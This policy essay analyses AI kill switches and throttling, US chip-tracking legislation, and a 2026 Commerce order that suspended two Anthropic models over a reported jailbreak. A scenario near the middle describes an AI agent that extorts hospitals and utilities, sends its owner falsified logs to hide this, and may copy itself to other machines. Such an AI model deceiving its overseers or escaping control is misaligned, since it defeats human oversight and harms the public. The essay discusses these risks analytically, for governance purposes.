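When a chip can only run or stop, comparing the probability of a threat with the ratio of the cost of stopping to the harm it would prevent is enough to decide whether to stop it. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) recommends the same rule to users of weather forecasts. Throttling adds a third option, which costs less than stopping but prevents less harm.

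Some illustrative figures show how this changes the decision. Nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a genuine threat does 100 units of harm if left alone. A full stop prevents all of it but costs 10 units, whether or not the threat was real. Throttling costs 3 units and prevents 60% of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected losses are:

- doing nothing: 100*p*
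- throttling: 3 + 40*p*
- stopping: 10

| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Throttle | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.8 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 10 | Nothing or throttle |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 10 | Throttle |
| 15% | 15 | 9 | 10 | Throttle |
| 17.5% | 17.5 | 10 | 10 | Throttle or stop |
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 10 | Stop |

Throttling is best between 5% and 17.5%, and stopping is best above that. Without the option to throttle, the holder would do nothing below 10% and stop the chip above it. The option therefore leads the holder to act on threats between 5% and 10% that would otherwise be ignored, and to slow the chip rather than stop it between 10% and 17.5%.

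At a 15% chance that the threat is real, throttling is better on average, with an expected loss of 9 units against 10 for stopping the chip. But if the threat is real, a holder who throttled loses 43 units, compared with 10 for one who stopped the chip. A holder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably stop the chip at a probability well below 17.5%.

The result also depends heavily on how much harm throttling prevents. If throttling prevents 20% of the harm instead of 60%, its expected loss becomes 3 + 80*p*. Throttling is then better than doing nothing only when *p* is above 15%, and better than stopping only when *p* is below 8.75%. No probability meets both conditions, so throttling is never the best choice.

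More generally, let *H* be the harm, *S* the cost of stopping, *T* the cost of throttling and *e* the share of the harm that throttling prevents. Throttling beats doing nothing when *p* is greater than *T*/(*eH*), and beats stopping when *p* is less than (*S* − *T*)/((1 − *e*)*H*). Both conditions can hold only if *e* is greater than *T*/*S*. With the figures above, throttling costs 30% as much as stopping, so it is worth using only if it prevents more than 30% of the harm.

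Larger harms lower both thresholds. If the harm were 1,000 units and the costs stayed the same, throttling would be best when the chance of a real threat was between 0.5% and 1.75%. The monitor described earlier raises about 1,000 false alarms for every nine real ones, so any one alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real. When the harm is 100 units, such an alarm does not justify even throttling until staff have ruled out more than 800 of the false alarms. When the harm is 1,000 units, the alarm alone justifies throttling the chips but not stopping them.

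### Threats that need time, and threats that do not

Slowing a dangerous system prevents harm only if somebody uses the extra time to intervene. Suppose an agent needs ten hours of computing to steal a company's customer records, and investigators need 24 hours to work out what it is doing. At full speed, the agent would finish before they did. At one fifth of the speed, the theft would take 50 hours, so they could stop it when it was nearly half done. If the investigation took 60 hours, the throttle would prevent nothing. And if the theft needed only ten minutes of computing, it would take 50 minutes at the slower speed and still succeed.

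Throttling is most useful against threats that need time or volume, such as a long series of break-ins, a flood of fraudulent messages or a research project with thousands of steps. It does little against a single destructive command or a single answer that tells a user how to make a weapon.

Even a long task may slow down less than the chip does, because agents spend part of their time waiting for websites and other programs, which a throttled chip doesn't affect. If an agent spends half its time on the model's calculations, an 80% cut in chip speed makes those calculations take five times as long but the whole task only three times as long. Copying a model's files to another machine mostly uses storage and network connections, so throttling might hardly slow an escape.

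Throttling could slow the attack in one of the Brown white paper's scenarios, but the firm that owns the agent would see no reason to use it. Over several weeks, an agent running in a rented data centre gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments from them. At a fifth of the speed, those weeks might become months. But the agent sends its owner falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues also warn that some agents may be able to set themselves up on other machines faster than anyone can detect them and issue an order. A throttle could help against such an agent only if it were already in place.

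A similar argument applies to slowing AI development as a whole. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, which by itself increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. The delay helps only if safety researchers use it to find better protection, just as slowing a chip helps only if investigators find out what is running on it.

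### A measure cheap enough to overuse

Michael Vermeer of RAND told Scientific American that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even if they have one, because they would lose money and competitive position by stopping a system (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). A company that would hesitate to shut down a profitable service might agree to slow it for a few hours. A bill before the US Congress would require developers to be able to throttle their systems as well as suspend them or shut them down.

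But because each throttle does little harm, throttling is easy to overuse. A holder who throttles whenever the probability reaches 5% will be wrong 19 times out of 20. With the figures above, 20 throttles cause 60 units of harm and prevent 60, so the policy only breaks even. At 2%, it takes 50 throttles to catch one real threat, causing 150 units of harm to prevent the same 60. No single decision would look excessive, and the losses would be spread across many customers who each lose a little time.

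Repeated false alarms also change how people behave. *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith's analysis of weather warnings, allows for only some recipients acting on a warning. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* subtracts value from a forecasting system as users lose trust in it. Data-centre operators who had had twenty needless slowdowns might look for chips without the controls, or press the authority to stop using them. If that raised the true cost of each throttle from 3 units to 5, throttling would be best only when the probability of a threat was between about 8% and 12.5%.

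Holders can also throttle for too long. The chip should stop once the probability passes 17.5%, but a holder who has already throttled it may feel less pressure to stop it. An order that lapsed after a few hours unless renewed would at least force the holder to decide again, and would also end throttles that nobody could still justify.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Any probability that an AI system will escape human control is largely a matter of judgement, because there is no record to check it against. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can compare thousands of predictions with the actual weather. Gan's calculations, for instance, start from a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI developers go at full speed from automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement.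 The same group has suggested capping the existential risk each company poses at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Those assessors would have to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk with no past cases to learn from.

Decision-makers would have even less evidence during an incident. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

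Throttling can be a reasonable compromise when the estimates are far apart. Suppose one official puts the probability at 4% and another at 20%. With the original figures, the first would do nothing and the second would stop the chip. Throttling is neither official's first choice, but its expected loss is only 0.6 units above that of the best option by the first official's estimate, and 1 unit above by the second's. Stopping the chip would be 6 units worse than the best option by the first estimate, and doing nothing would be 10 units worse by the second.

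The compromise fails if throttling prevents only 20% of the harm. The second official would then see throttling as 9 units worse than stopping the chips, nearly as bad as doing nothing. So officials who cannot agree on how likely a threat is need to at least roughly agree on whether slowing the chips would work.

### How long to wait for better evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Flood managers face a similar problem. According to *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods*, forecasts are less accurate at longer lead times, so early action relies on weaker evidence, but the measures still possible later may be less effective.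 Throttling AI chips lets the holder of that power take some action early and decide on the rest when the evidence has improved.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a formal argument for this kind of restraint. It considers how a regulator should control a new technology when the company developing it may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. It proves that a cap on how fast the company can scale up, adjusted as new information arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. In the model, nobody can undo an increase in scale, so growing slowly now lets the regulator halt later at a lower scale. The paper is about the pace of a whole technology, but the same reasoning applies to a suspicious program on a chip. If the program does its damage gradually, slowing it reduces the damage done before the evidence comes in.

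For a single suspicious program, the value of waiting depends on how much harm people can still prevent or repair. If an agent is deleting files and the owner has backups, spending a day investigating while the chip is throttled does little harm. If the agent is about to publish the design of a pathogen, investigators who find evidence a day later cannot undo the publication. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that, for AI agents in finance, reviewing an agent's actions or being able to undo some of them cannot replace preventing irreversible harm. In the calculation above, harm that comes early and cannot be undone lowers the share that throttling prevents. If four fifths of the harm is done before the investigators finish, that share is at most 20%, and the holder must again choose between doing nothing and stopping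 the chip, with the line at 10%.

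## The dispute over switches in exported chips

A company that believes its own government has wrongly stopped its chips can go to court at home, but it might have nobody to appeal to if a foreign government stopped them. American firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a switch built into them would probably be under American control. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed tracking exported chips, China's government asked whether some of them already contained a switch, and the question of who should control one became a trade dispute. There is no public record of anyone remotely shutting down an exported AI chip.

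### A smuggling bill and a Chinese inquiry

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

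Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025 to catch such diversions. The first draft would have made the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips and study further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use. Detecting a smuggled chip requires only knowing where it is, but hindering its use could mean slowing or stopping the chip.

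The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act called for a study of ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work. Critics thought this could lead to kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that officials could well require them later, since RAND and CNAS had already proposed chips that stop working without a licence.

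On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to shut chips down remotely. It asked the company to explain itself and hand over supporting documents.

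In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A buyer cannot easily check that. Even if it is true, a later firmware update might add a switch, and a Chinese buyer has reason to wonder whether the US government could order Nvidia to write such an update.

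### What the Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

Both versions define a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds:

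- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by a company based in the US, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

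A chip security mechanism could consist of a person in a data centre checking serial numbers against a list. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the mechanism after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could also verify who owns an exported chip, keep a record of its location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or shipping it. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to chips not meant for AI data centres.

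The bill's timeline became longer and its requirements less strict as it moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March text with the original. Huizenga's June text loosened one more requirement.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of failed checks or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may require them |
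| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman, who has no legal training, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date can bring missing chips back for the day or borrow substitutes.

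Under the June text, a chip that fails a check keeps running. Once the responsible company has had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, it may have to report the failure to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that enforces export controls. Anyone who breaks the rules faces penalties under existing export law, whose procedures largely shield Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

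### Whether the Act forbids a kill switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it rules out kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), sent to members of Congress the day before the committee vote, assured them that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips work.

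Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing combines a location check with an automatic limit on what a chip does outside a permitted area. The clause makes clear that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require such mechanisms, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them.

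This could matter because the same text lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study, which may cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future Secretary might argue that this includes disabling a chip. An exporter could reasonably reply that the listed mechanisms are all ways to find out whether someone has diverted a chip, and that the clause shows Congress was wary of going further. The exporter's reading seems to me to fit the plain English better, but the words "may not" would have removed the doubt.

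### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, names the Chip Security Act as part of the package.

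These accounts describe tracking but mention no power to disable chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of tracking will probably become law. If the one-year deadline survives, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose tracking.

### How to locate a chip

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI into three groups, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how close each mechanism was to practical use. Ansari rated software-based location checks "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research, and rated remote disabling one stage further from practical use.

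A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, or it could be close to the server on a congested network.

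A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light allows. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and have another machine answer in its place. The check is therefore good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but a slow or missing reply does not establish that the chip has been moved.

The equipment is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031, excluding companies' compliance costs.

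In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence because it is one side's memory of a private conversation and he co-sponsored the bill.

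On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The companies will use it to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). So Nvidia can track chips for customers who cooperate, but this doesn't show whether the software would withstand tampering by a smuggler.

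The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It concludes that location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, and that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds that the checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their value and have received too little attention. CSET favours a central system of signal-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up the leads.

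CSET proposes that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran them would be reporting on its own customers.

### Why buyers object to a switch held abroad

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, raised this objection in 2024, before the bill. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, he attacked the RAND and CNAS licensing proposals because the US government could unilaterally shut down other countries' computing. He noted that American officials were themselves alarmed that China might remotely disable connected cars on US roads or cranes in US ports. He argued that they could hardly expect other governments to accept the same risk from American chips, and that even close allies might refuse.

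Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical. Remote disabling would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage". A government with that leverage might never need to use the switch, because the possibility would affect every negotiation about tariffs or military bases. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip would weaken the threat, but Ansari found no such arrangement designed in detail.

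Ukraine's dispute with SpaceX shows how hard it can be to establish whether a foreign supplier has used such a power. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says restrictions on the company's Starshield satellite network are hampering Ukraine's defences against drones. SpaceX denies throttling the network.

Castro also predicted that buyers would turn elsewhere, because China already had a stock of chips and was developing its own supply, and because governance features would add cost without giving customers anything they wanted. This prediction is untested, since nobody sells a leading AI chip with a foreign-held off-switch. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but years of American export restrictions could explain that without any fear of switches. Buyers with no comparable alternative might accept a switch for a while, but they would also have a strong reason to fund an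 alternative.

Nvidia's main argument against kill switches is that they make chips less secure. Reber calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

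Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but much of it is sound. Anyone who stole the key to a stop command could shut down thousands of chips at once. The danger is smaller with an operating licence, and smaller still with a location check that cannot control the chip. Even so, a location check adds software that attackers might exploit and a database that spies might target. Reber's examples of vulnerable equipment, such as hospital scanners and games consoles, mostly fall outside the Act, which covers data-centre chips.

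China objects to the restrictions more generally, so removing a kill switch from the Act would not resolve its complaint. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill and accused the US of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Tracking, narrow triggers and fewer bans

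Supporters of tracking answer the objection to shutdown switches by proposing that Commerce be able to locate chips but not disable them. Commerce then couldn't shut down a foreign hospital's computing, by mistake or in a trade war, but it also couldn't shut down smuggled chips. If investigators learned that a thousand chips had reached a military laboratory, they could prosecute the seller and refuse future exports, but the laboratory could keep using the chips.

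A middle course would allow disabling only after proven diversion. Castro's own example shows the appeal: an Indian company buys 10,000 chips and resells them to a Chinese firm, and the issuer then refuses to renew their licences. The hard part is deciding what counts as proof. Suppose a million exported chips undergo location checks and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. If 90% of the diverted chips fail the check, and so do 2% of the legitimate ones because of faults and slow networks, there are 9,000 real diversions among 28,800 failures. A switch triggered by a failed check would stop 19,800 chips belonging to lawful owners. (These figures are illustrative.)

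An inspection could clear most of those owners, because the inspectors would find the chips where they should be. If the chips were missing, the owner would have to account for them. Missing chips would be much stronger evidence than a failed signal, though the inspection would not show where they had gone. An inspection takes days or weeks, which is tolerable for smuggling but far too slow for an AI system that is already out of control.

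Narrow rules on when a chip may be disabled also have to bind whoever controls the switch. The hardware that stops a smuggled chip could equally stop a lawful one, so a foreign buyer would be relying on American law and on the restraint of the administration in office. The buyer would be better protected if an outside body first had to confirm that the chip had been smuggled, provided the chip could not be disabled without that body's signature.

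Tracking might also reduce the need for blanket export bans. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if exporters could show where their chips were, governments could target controls more precisely and companies could more easily prove compliance. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too" (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). Huizenga's June text would have Commerce recommend looser controls for some countries if their chips carried security mechanisms.

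The December package offers China no such bargain. Alongside the tracking rules, it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Any relaxation would more likely benefit countries that smugglers route chips through, where legitimate buyers now face suspicion.

Foster wants to go further than tracking chips. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced AI chips. The licence would be verified before a chip could connect. That would bring back the power to stop a chip by refusing permission, and Congress would have to decide who could refuse and whether a foreign owner could appeal.

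## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

While Congress was still debating what to build into exported chips, the Commerce Department used export law to stop two AI models. On 12 June 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By midnight the company had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every user in the world. Commerce had no technical means of stopping the models, so Anthropic carried out the order itself, without any hardware intervention.

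### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

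| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11–12 June | Several companies reportedly warn senior officials about the models |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.; Anthropic withdraws both models that night |
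| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

The letter required Anthropic, effective immediately, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, although the letter did not tell it to switch anything off.

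Access returned in two stages, starting with Mythos 5 for users the government had approved. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the more restricted public version, which stayed offline.

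Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He cited an evaluation by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) takes these terms from Lutnick's letter and criticises the government for negotiating them in private.

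### A private letter with immediate effect

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. An agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a draft and invites comments. BIS can bypass this process with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the order was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

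The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover every foreign person.

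### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only text crosses the border. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

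Under a separate doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model is not a release in this sense, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. The essay compares a model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

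Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access might let a foreign company extract much of what the weights contain through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The second, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers could be controlled technology, such as the information needed to build a cyberattack tool. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter targeted the models as a whole and named no particular outputs.

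Commerce's position is strongest for employees who handle the weights directly. But a control limited to them would have left ordinary users unaffected, and Rozenshtein points out it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

No court had settled any of this when Commerce withdrew the controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to annul the order a week earlier, on 23 June, and the case was still pending. Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, told businesses in a similar position that cooperation might bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is probably sound advice for a company losing customers every day, but if every company follows it, courts may never test the government's reading of the law.

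### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, published the administration's version on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that breached the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government had acted reluctantly.

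Sacks did not name the partner, but press reports identified it as Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic later referred to a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with governments.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic published its own account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. Broadly, the testers had presented the work to the model as routine software repair. Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass.

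The company later published test results to support this. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the findings at Anthropic's request, concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

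Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what the bypass had produced. Most of this evidence comes from the company or from people who sided with it, but outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison on rival models, and the government disclosed no specific threat that would contradict the evidence.

Sacks also worried about what a bypass might produce next. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find one eventually. An official who saw the first bypass could reasonably have asked how far it went. Testing could have answered that, but the decision came within about a day of the first reported warnings.

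The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to judge. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so it was able to address the problem, though not immediately. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

### How much warning Anthropic had

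Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A government official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived more than four hours after the call.

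Even by the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day to examine the claim and respond. The company said officials had described the evidence only verbally and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

It was also unclear which concern Anthropic had to answer. Sacks wrote about a jailbreak. Lutnick's letter referred to military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere. Semafor reported a third concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A better classifier would address the jailbreak but not a partner company's ties to China.

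### A decision without a published standard

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". No published rule set out how dangerous a model had to be, how sure officials had to be of the danger, or why Fable 5 qualified when models with overlapping abilities did not.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade it to restore access and who would make that decision.

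At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

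Anthropic reports that CAISI later judged both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 to be extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see how its assessment supported the order. If it reached that view only afterwards, the government acted before its own specialists had finished their assessment.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would get a score on four points:

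- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first point. It would score high on the last, because the technique is simple and now public. The proposal does not yet specify what combined score would justify a government taking a model offline. A company's own scoring system also needs an outside check, since the company loses money when the score is high.

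### The cost of stopping everyone

The letter cited concern about foreign military intelligence, but the order stopped customers in Ohio, hospitals in Canada and engineers at Anthropic's offices from using the models. It also covered Mythos 5, even though the reported bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards and only selected partners had access to Mythos 5. A licence requirement for particular countries or partners would have been closer to the stated concern, but easier to evade, because users can disguise their location and an American can pass answers on to anyone. The think tank R Street raises the same evasion problem with the actual order.

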